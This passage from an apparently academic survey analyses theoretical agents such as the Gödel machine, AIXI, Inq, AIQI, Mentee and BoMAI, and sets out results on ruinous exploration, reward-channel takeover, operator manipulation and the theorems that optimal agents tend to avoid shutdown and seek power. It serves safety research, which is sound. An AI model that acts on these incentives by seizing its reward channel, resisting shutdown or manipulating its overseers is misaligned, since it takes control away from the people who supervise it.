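The first two rows are good evidence that agents can substantially improve their own code. Comparisons between rows are much less informative because the systems used different language models and partly different problems. Scores of 56.7 and 78.3 percent correspond to solving 34 and 47 of 60 problems, and a better language model could account for much of that gap.

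The Huxley-Gödel Machine is meant to recover part of the original idea. A Gödel machine evaluates a rewrite by all its consequences, including later rewrites, whereas a benchmark score measures only the present agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. For example, an agent that solves 35 percent of the problems but whose descendants reach 50 percent is a better parent than one that solves 40 percent but whose descendants reach only 42 percent.

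Other successors make more of the system editable. HyperAgents can also change the procedure that modifies them, which brings them closer to Schmidhuber's design. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that these systems still mostly change how the agent decides and runs, and that it remains an open question whether the agent's wider software environment could evolve too.

### The guarantee that testing gives up

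If the axioms are true, a Gödel machine's proof covers the machine's whole remaining life, while a benchmark score covers only the problems in the benchmark. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) points out that benchmark gains do not by themselves establish safety, generality or improvement on other kinds of problems. The proof also compares making a rewrite now with waiting for a different one, which no test measures.

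Even on the benchmark, the best score in a large archive tends to overstate the winning agent's ability. Suppose 100 agents each have a 50 percent chance of solving any problem, and each attempts 60 problems. If their results are independent, the best score will be around 66 percent, purely by luck. Testing the winner on fresh problems would reveal this. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. This helps, but if many rewrites are tested on the same hidden problems, some will again pass by luck.

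In return, testing can find useful changes that nobody could prove useful, probably including most improvements to software built around a language model. The archive also keeps old versions, so developers can go back if a change turns out badly, whereas a Gödel machine that has overwritten itself may have no earlier version to restore. But testing means running modified code before anyone has established how it behaves. If an agent can access the internet or important files during a test, a bad modification can do damage before the test ends.

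### Does proof make these agents safe?

If its axioms are true, a Gödel machine will not make a rewrite that lowers its expected utility. This is an advantage over a system that relies on tests, and it would be very valuable if the utility function captured everything its designers cared about. But the proof covers only the utility function they wrote, which may not match what they meant.

A Gödel machine can seek power if it proves that doing so would increase its expected utility. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine with 100 years to live, which might prove that it should spend the first ten building faster hardware out of the physical resources around it. Suppose it earns no reward while building, and afterwards earns reward in proportion to its speed. It then earns more reward overall if the new hardware is more than about 11 percent faster, since 90 × 1.11 is about 100. Whether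 somebody else owns the resources makes no difference unless ownership affects the utility function.

AIXItl has the same weakness. Suppose one program does the work the teacher wants and estimates its reward at 50, while another pressures the teacher into giving higher rewards and estimates 80. If both estimates have proofs, AIXItl follows the second program. The proof requirement excludes programs that overestimate their reward, but it doesn't exclude programs that obtain reward in ways the designers would strongly object to.

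The proof requirement also doesn't make early exploration safe. A Gödel machine follows its initial policy, without any proof, until the searcher finds the first rewrite. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that searches for fuel in a partly unknown environment and dies if it runs out or falls off a cliff. If its initial policy explores at random, the robot may fall off the cliff long before the searcher finds a rewrite.

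Designers could write safety into the utility function, for example by subtracting 1,000 points whenever the machine injures a person. The axioms would then have to define an injury in terms the machine can reason about, such as sensor readings, and an injury that the sensors miss would not lower the utility. Schmidhuber also allows utility functions that measure the worst case instead of the average. This would make the machine more cautious, but if the axioms allow every action to end in disaster, all policies have the same worst case and the machine cannot prove that any rewrite is better.

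## Agents guaranteed to learn any environment, and why they come to harm

AIXItl and the Gödel machine act on what they can prove, but proof alone can't tell an agent what will happen when it does something it has never tried. In theory, there are other agents that are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible in any computable environment, whatever they believed at the start. These agents have to keep trying everything, which eventually destroys or disables them in a dangerous environment.

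### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this goal. Let V* be the best value still attainable in the true environment μ after the history so far. A policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, with probability 1,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0 .$$

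It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if only the average shortfall goes to zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\;\to\;0 .$$

A weakly optimal agent can go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a shrinking fraction of its time.

Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. An agent that pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 bad pulls in the first million steps, or 0.1 percent. It meets the weak condition here but not the strong one, because its value dips by the same amount before every bad pull. If the agent instead pulls the worse lever with probability 1/t at step t, the dips shrink to zero and it meets both conditions. It still pulls the worse lever infinitely often, about 14 times in the first million steps and 21 times in the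 first billion.

### AIXI can stop exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but in 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that it is not, because it eventually stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with a simplified agent. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives nothing before some unknown step i and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and each i = 0, 1, 2, … has probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)). Future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

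Taking action 0 forever has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries action 1 at the start, it has a 1/4 chance of earning 1 forever. Otherwise it earns nothing for that step and goes back to action 0, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying action 1 is therefore worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore.

Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every i up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent doesn't try again. Waiting won't change this, because taking action 0 gives the agent no information about action 1. By the same calculation, a failed try at step 9 would have been enough to stop it from trying again. If action 1 starts to pay at step one million, the agent never finds out and from then on earns half of what it could,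 so it is neither strongly nor weakly optimal.

AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, shows that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. But its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong forever.

### Bad priors

The agent above at least explored for a while. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a badly chosen prior can prevent AIXI from taking even one exploratory action. Pick any computable policy π and a small number ε. Let ξ be AIXI's usual mixture of environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. The "dogmatic" prior is

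$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so their weights stay at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. Deviating from π brings no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is below ε. AIXI therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to be worth more than ε.

With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99 percent of the weight. If π always presses a left button that gives a reward of 0.02, AIXI will keep pressing it even if the right button gives a reward of 1. It deviates from π only if the future reward it expects from following π falls to about 0.01, because the punishment would then take little away.

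A bad prior does much less damage in Solomonoff induction, where changing the universal machine adds only a limited number of errors. This is because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the action it took. Requiring that the new machine can run the old one's programs with a short interpreter doesn't prevent the problem, since with ε = 0.01 the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs an interpreter of only 7 bits.

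Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its behavior depends on the choice of machine. A designer could use a dogmatic prior to hold AIXI to a safe policy, but would first have to write that policy down. The agent would also abandon the policy if the expected reward from following it fell too low.

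### Agents that never quite stop exploring

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that better exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate these problems. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs. The agent acts as if that environment were the true one for a whole effective horizon, the period that carries nearly all of the discount weight, and then draws again. The true environment always keeps some probability, so the agent keeps drawing it. An environment that wrongly predicts higher reward loses probability when the agent draws it and tests the prediction.

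BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, combines AIXI with an agent that seeks information. The information gain from an observation measures how far the observation shifts the agent's beliefs. For example, learning which of two equally likely environments is real gains one bit. If the information BayesExp could expect to gain within a horizon exceeds a threshold that falls over time, it spends the whole horizon exploring. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. If its prior contains 20 bits of uncertainty, it can expect to gain at most 20 bits in its whole life, so exploration becomes rare.

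Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to yield as much information as possible. At every step, it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

$$\rho=\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^{2}(m+1)},\;\eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\},$$

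where V^IG is the information that the expedition was expected to yield when it began and η is a constant. Inq never commits itself to finishing an expedition. For an expedition of three steps, ρ is at most 1/36, so Inq completes one from a given start with a probability of at most 1 in 46,656.

The newest of these agents is AIQI, which Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe as the first universal agent that needs no model of its environment. AIQI directly predicts the future reward that will follow each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small fixed probability τ, it picks an action at random instead. Kim and Lee set τ to at most ε(1−γ)/10, where γ is the discount per step, so that AIQI comes within ε of the best value. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is at most one random choice per 10,000 steps on average.

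| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Acts on a randomly drawn environment for one horizon | Expected shortfall goes to zero |
| BayesExp | Seeks information for one horizon if it expects to learn enough | Weak |
| Inq | Joins expeditions with a probability that depends on the expected information | Strong, if its horizon stays bounded |
| AIQI | Takes random actions at a fixed rate | Strong up to ε, given a "grain of truth" |

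The grain-of-truth condition requires AIQI's predictor to give some weight to the true distribution of AIQI's own future rewards. That distribution depends on AIQI's behavior, which depends on the predictor. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it.

These guarantees set no limit on how long learning takes, and Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates of convergence are probably impossible for such large classes of environments. No program can run a fully general agent of this kind, as Lattimore and Hutter prove. For any computable deterministic policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent deviates from the policy and 0 otherwise. The policy always gets 0 there, although 1 is always available.

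### Why random choices make strong optimality possible

Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. This result doesn't directly apply to Inq, because they define a policy as a function that gives one action for each history, and Inq chooses partly at random.

In the proof's first environment, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy may still choose "down" occasionally. But after some step T, it must never do so for a block of steps long enough to carry a quarter of the discount weight, because every such block would lower its value by at least 1/8. The second environment is identical except that, after step T, a complete block of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". A deterministic policy acts the same in both environments, so it never unlocks this reward.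 Its value stays at 1/2 or less, although at least 3/4 is attainable.

A random policy can complete such blocks infinitely often while its shortfall goes to zero. Suppose a block is three steps long, and at step t the agent chooses "down" with probability 1/t^(1/3). By step one million this probability is only 1 percent, so the expected loss is small. The chance of three in a row is about 1/t, and the sum of these chances grows without limit, so the agent keeps completing blocks. Inq decides afresh at every step because its value would drop sharply each time it committed to a whole block.

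Leike and Hutter still listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible in 2015. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used an agent called Inq to show that the impossibility applies only to deterministic policies. Their proof requires that the agent not become ever more farsighted as it ages, and they suspect that no agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal without this condition.

### The "try everything" lemma

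In 2020 Cohen and colleagues showed that exploring this much is ruinous in a dangerous environment. Their theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of its horizon. Without this assumption, an agent might keep receiving the maximum reward and have no reason to explore further.

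The central step is a lemma about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. For any computable policy, any number of steps m, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, such an agent will, with probability 1, infinitely often follow that policy for m steps from that situation.

To see why, suppose a robot keeps passing a lever that it has pulled three times without any benefit, and it never pulls it again. A second environment is identical to the real one except that the fourth pull brings the maximum reward forever. A short addition to the program for the real environment produces the second one, so the second is computable and the robot's guarantee must cover it. The robot sees the same things in both environments because it never makes the fourth pull. In the second, it is always one pull away from a value of 1, yet by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below 1 by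 some margin. The shortfall therefore doesn't go to zero, which contradicts strong optimality. So the robot must pull the lever a fourth time, and by the same argument a fifth and a sixth.

The proof extends to longer sequences one step at a time. If the robot completes the first two steps of a three-step sequence infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from the imagined reward, so it must sometimes take the third step.

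An event counts as accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed computable policy would have at least a fixed probability of causing the event within a fixed number of steps. By the lemma, the agent never stops trying that policy. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000. The lemma therefore gives the theorem that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

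When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome, in which the agent can no longer reach that event, incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world that can no longer reach its own destruction must have lost much of its ability to act. They prove a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, covering situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

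One of the authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

### How much the theorem implies

The theorem applies to every event, not only to what happens to the agent. An agent that could poison a reservoir or delete a hospital's records will eventually do so unless the opportunity disappears. People may care more about such harm than about whether the agent survives.

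The theorem gives no time limit, however. An agent might need longer than the age of the universe to try a dangerous sequence of 50 actions, so a machine that operates for ten years may never try it. The word "incapacitated" can also sound worse than the outcome is. If somebody bolts a gate across the stairs, falling down them becomes inaccessible, and the robot has lost almost nothing. But destruction of any kind becomes inaccessible only when every recurring way for it to happen has been removed.

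Designers could avoid the result by having the agent rule out some environments from the start, such as those where jumping off a roof leads to paradise. The agent would then have no reason to jump. Its guarantee would no longer cover the excluded environments, which seems a small loss in this case. But designers would have to make such exclusions for every danger, including those they haven't thought of.

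### Why a ruined agent counts as optimal

An agent that destroys itself can still count as optimal, because it is judged only against the best value still attainable. Suppose a left door leads to a reward of 0.6 at every step, and a right door leads to a room with no exit and no reward. Once the agent goes through the right door, even the best policy earns 0, so the agent's shortfall is zero from then on.

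Lattimore and Hutter pointed out in 2011 that an agent would count as optimal even if it deliberately walked into a "hell" state, and they thought this was unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps. By this standard, the agent in the locked room does better than the cautious agent that earned 0.5 forever when it could have earned 1.

Regret is a stricter measure. It adds up all the reward an agent has lost since the start compared with the best policy, so in this example it grows by 0.6 at every step. No agent can keep regret low in every environment with traps. If the doors look identical, an agent that picks left in one world will also pick left in the world where left is the trap. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

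Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than low regret because it doesn't count past mistakes, so it is more surprising that even this requirement leads to ruin. Leike and Hutter had expressed a similar worry in 2015, writing that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Does AIQI come to the same end?

AIQI is optimal only up to ε, so the 2020 theorem doesn't directly cover it. Kim and Lee don't examine whether its exploration is dangerous, so the following argument is an inference from their definition of the agent.

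At every step, AIQI takes each of its available actions with a probability of at least τ/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. From any situation, it therefore carries out a given sequence of k actions with a probability of at least (τ/|A|)^k. Suppose a situation keeps recurring from which some policy would destroy the agent within k steps with a probability of at least δ. Each separate recurrence then destroys AIQI with a probability of at least

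$$\delta\cdot\Big(\frac{\tau}{|A|}\Big)^{k}.$$

This number doesn't shrink over time, so the chance of surviving n recurrences goes to zero as n grows. AIQI's destruction therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible, as for Inq. The argument doesn't depend on the No Heaven assumption or the grain of truth, and it applies to every agent that takes random actions at a fixed rate, no matter how badly it learns.

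With τ = 0.0001 and four actions, a single fatal action has a probability of at least 1 in 40,000 at each opportunity. A robot that makes one decision per second beside an open shaft could expect to fall in within about 11 hours. If the fatal sequence takes three specific actions, random choices alone would need about 6 × 10^13 opportunities, or two million years at that rate. AIQI's exploration is therefore a serious danger when one action can be fatal, but a remote one when disaster takes several. Inq explores less often over time, but it plans expeditions to whatever it knows least about, which may include the shaft.

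### Survivors underestimate their risk

AIXI avoids much of this danger because it explores only when it expects a benefit, but it has another weakness. Some of the environments in its mixture assign probabilities to the next observation that add up to less than 1, because a program may run forever without producing any output. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. They show that AIXI treats death exactly like a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever.

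Every risky environment has a safe twin that gives the same observations in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Whenever AIXI survives a step that carried some risk, the safe twin gains weight relative to the risky environment. Only death could favor the risky environment, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death.

Suppose a robot drives along the edge of a loading dock, and each trip has a 1 percent chance of a fatal fall. If it starts by assigning equal probability to this dock and to an identical one with no risk, its odds that the dock is risky fall to about 0.37 to 1 after 100 safe trips and about 1 to 23,000 after 1,000, although the next trip is just as dangerous as the first. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, given the actions it takes, goes to zero with probability 1, whatever the true risk.

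The robot's reasoning is sound. Only about one robot in 23,000 would survive 1,000 trips along a dock that dangerous, so survival is strong evidence of safety. But every robot that does survive this long on a dangerous dock is overconfident, and it plans its next trip as if the dock were safer than it is.

AIXI loses its caution only about dangers it has already survived. If it never jumps off a cliff, the risky environment and its safe twin assign the same probabilities to everything it sees, so it can go on believing that the jump would kill it.

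Whether the agent seeks or avoids death also depends on how the designers scale the rewards. Death counts as a reward of 0, which is the worst outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Martin and colleagues prove that if all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will choose certain death whenever it can. In most other theories of learning agents, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the agent's behavior.

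### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it wants to learn more, it hands the next action over to a mentor, who might be a person or an existing system that people trust. The rest of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI would. It hands over with probability

$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^{2}(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

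Here V^IG_{m,k} is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of the mentor's actions. It includes information about both the environment and the mentor's habits. The weights add up to 1, so β never exceeds 1. As in Inq's rule, Mentee considers periods of every length and makes a new decision at each step.

Mentee has two guarantees, which hold with probability 1 if its horizon is bounded and its initial beliefs give some weight to the true environment and the mentor's true policy:

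- The probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.
- In the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the value of following the mentor.

The first holds because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, but would gain an infinite amount of information if it kept deferring at some fixed rate. The second holds because Mentee eventually predicts accurately what would happen if it followed the mentor. If that were better than its own plan, it would switch.

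The mentor doesn't have to be especially skilled, and Mentee can learn to do better than the mentor. But if the mentor never pulls a certain lever, Mentee may never find out that the lever gives a high reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The theorem also doesn't guarantee safety outside exploration. Mentee could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believes that its actions are safe.

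Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. A dispenser at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 on three visits out of four. Each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 percent of steps.

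The test shows that the method can work when the mentor is reliable and the agent's model suits the world. Mentee started with a model in which each cell was empty or held a wall, a dispenser or a trap. An agent in a real building would not start with a complete list of what it could encounter, and the people supervising it may not know where all the hazards are.

### Delegation and pessimism

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also relies on a mentor but obtains a stronger guarantee from stronger assumptions. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. Its regret stays finite over its whole life, and losses from an early fall into a trap count toward that regret. The environment must have finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent, and the mentor must always have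 some chance of choosing the best action. If that chance is 1 percent, the agent may have to watch about 100 of the mentor's choices in a state before it sees the best one. In an environment where no situation ever recurs exactly, such as a long conversation, the agent would always depend on the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that collects its most probable world models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, then picks the policy whose worst result among these models is best. Suppose a shortcut is worth 0.9 in a model with 90 percent probability and 0 in a model with the other 10 percent, while the usual route is worth 0.6 in both. AIXI would take the shortcut, because its expected value is 0.81. A pessimistic agent whose set includes both models would take the usual route.

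Such an agent would rarely explore on its own, so it too defers to a mentor, and it has both of Mentee's guarantees. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers choose, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. The designers don't need to list the events they fear. The proof assumes that the agent's models include worlds that fit all its experience so far but in which such an event ends all reward. This reverses the argument behind the "try everything" lemma, because the agent allows for the possibility that an untried action leads to hell rather than heaven.

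However, the agent also avoids harmless novelties. If nobody has ever opened a certain window, a very pessimistic agent won't open it either, even if the room is stuffy. The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful things that the mentor has already done.

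## Whether these models predict power-seeking

An agent that has stopped exploring can still be dangerous if controlling its surroundings or people would help it reach its goal. The argument is simplest for AIXI because we know that AIXI maximises the total of the numbers arriving on its reward channel. When we don't know an agent's goal, the argument needs a claim about most possible goals, and several researchers have tried to prove one.

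### Taking over the reward channel

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied versions of AIXI with a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets the agent replace anything it observes, including its reward. They argued that a reward maximiser would use the box to give itself the highest possible reward. If the environment can also alter the agent's code, under reasonable assumptions a reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as intended, because it learns nothing from inputs it has chosen itself.

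Seizing the reward channel is worthwhile only for an agent that is patient and likely to succeed. Suppose a teacher's rewards average 0.7 per step. An attempt to seize the channel earns nothing for 100 steps, then 1 per step forever if it succeeds or 0 if it fails. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, AIXI should try if its chance of success is above about 77 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99, it should never try, because even certain success is equivalent to receiving only about 0.37 per step from the start.

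Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain how an agent might discover this option. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Their argument rests on six assumptions, which in simplified form are:

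1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action can probably manage it.
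6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker agents in a game, if winning is possible.

Once the test succeeds, the agent has a reason to control the camera for as long as possible and to stop people from interfering. More resources would always make its control slightly more secure, so it would compete with people for them.

The third and fourth assumptions partly depend on each other. Suppose AIXI earns 0.7 per step and could earn 1 per step over the next 1,000 steps by controlling the camera, a gain of 300 points. If the intended hypothesis is ten bits shorter, the other hypothesis has a probability of 1/1,025, so the test is worth about 0.3 points. AIXI would then skip a test that forfeits one step's reward. If the difference is five bits, the test is worth about 9 points and AIXI would run it. A designer could therefore prevent the test with a strong enough prior, but would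 need such a prior for every way of interfering with the channel.

### BoMAI: an agent with nothing to gain outside its room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to remove the incentive to seek power instead. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in episodes and maximises only the current episode's reward. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the agent's computer and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing that happens outside can raise the reward the agent is working for. As with Mentee, a human mentor does the exploring.

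BoMAI could still act on a false model of the world, such as one in which an episode's reward depends on what happens outside the room a year later. Its prior therefore penalises models according to how much memory they need. By making the penalty strong enough, the designers can bring the probability that the agent eventually stops using such models as close to 1 as they like.

The proof assumes that the prior gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's policy, and that any accurate model involving outside events needs more memory than the true model of the room. The room must also be sealed. These conditions are demanding. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so a false model could lead the agent to do damage early on. BoMAI may also manipulate the operator into giving high rewards within an episode, and the operator may leave the room and act on what the agent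 said. Still, the design shows that reward maximisation alone doesn't imply ambition. Ambition also requires that the agent can increase the rewards it cares about by acting on the outside world, or at least believes that it can.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider agents whose goals we don't know and measure an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their agents act in a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function R gives each state a number.

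Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions, and let V*_R(s, γ) be the highest discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from state s. The power of s is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

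Suppose a robot can enter either an "off" state, which it can never leave, or a hallway, from which it can go to any of three rooms and stay there. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

These figures depend on D. If D rewarded only the off state, that state would have the most power. The theorem avoids this dependence by taking any reward function and counting the ways to rearrange its rewards among the states. In the example, four different rewards can be distributed over the off state and the three rooms in 24 ways, and the off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them. A robot that maximises its long-run average reward therefore stays on in the other 18.

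The proof swaps the rewards of the off state and the first room. Whenever the off state is best, the swap makes the first room best. Different arrangements of rewards stay different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favor staying on as favor shutting down. The general theorem applies when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another after the states are relabelled in some way. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown, since an agent that has been shut down cannot reach any other outcome.

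The result depends on the robot caring about the long run. If it cares only about the next step, it compares the off state with the hallway, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward. Turner and colleagues also stress that real tasks are often only partly observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal. The theorem doesn't directly cover AIXI, because AIXI sees only part of its environment and its histories never repeat. But AIXI's incentive to secure its reward follows from a goal we already know, so the argument for that incentive doesn't require counting possible goals.

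### When more power is a detour

Turner and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that optimal agents seek power by definition. From one state, going north leads to a power of 3/4 and going northeast to only 2/3, yet going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3 and going north with probability 1/3.

A simple map gives the same numbers. Suppose that only final rooms give a reward. The northeast path leads to a junction with two of these rooms. The north path leads to a third room, and also to the same junction by a longer route. The agent can reach all three rooms by going north, so it has more power there. But an agent that already knows which room is best gains nothing from being able to reach the others. Each room is equally likely to be the best, and in two cases out of three the northeast path gets there sooner.

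Power can also depend on what an agent knows. As Turner and colleagues point out, there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win. In one of their examples, the agent can go left, where it knows how to reach two final states, or right, where it knows how to reach one. The right side has two more final states, but only one action in an astronomically large number leads to each. With uniformly random rewards, the right side has more power in theory (3/4 against 2/3), but this agent can achieve more on the left (2/3 against 1/2).

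The ideal measure can therefore point in the wrong direction for a bounded agent. It also ignores that an agent can gain power by learning more about the world. In this example, an agent that starts by acting at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has found the three easy final states, and to 5/6 if it ever finds all five.

### Agents that do not optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that a decision rule be *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. More precisely, suppose that for every goal under which the rule favors outcome set A, there are n rearranged goals under which it favors set B, and that no two original goals share a rearranged one. Then at least n times as many rearrangements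 of any goal make the rule favor B as make it favor A.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. The table counts the assignments in which each result is more likely.

| Decision rule | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
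| Choose the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, strongly favoring higher utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

An agent that minimises its utility survives as often as one that maximises it, because two of the three outcomes require survival. The fourth rule, satisficing, is to settle for an outcome that is "good enough", and some researchers have hoped that agents that follow it would be safer. In this example, satisficing weakens the tendency to survive, since survival and death are equally likely in four of the six arrangements, but it doesn't reverse that tendency.

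The fifth rule shows how little the theorem requires. It picks an outcome without regard to the agent's goal, but the agent still has to bring that outcome about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random.

The tendency to seek power therefore depends on competence. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, whatever values the designers give to keys and swords, so it isn't retargetable in this sense. A more capable algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms. If it stays in the first room because keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two values will make it leave to fetch a sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, so agents would show stronger power-seeking tendencies as they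 improve. If so, the absence of power-seeking in weak systems is poor evidence that stronger ones won't seek power.

A designer can retarget Levin search by changing its checker, but this only changes which string it prints. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, and printing a string is closer to an action. AIXItl chooses policies by their long-run reward, but the theorem for choices based on expected utility doesn't directly apply to it, because its choice also depends on which claims have short proofs, and rearranging the rewards can change which claims do.

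### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

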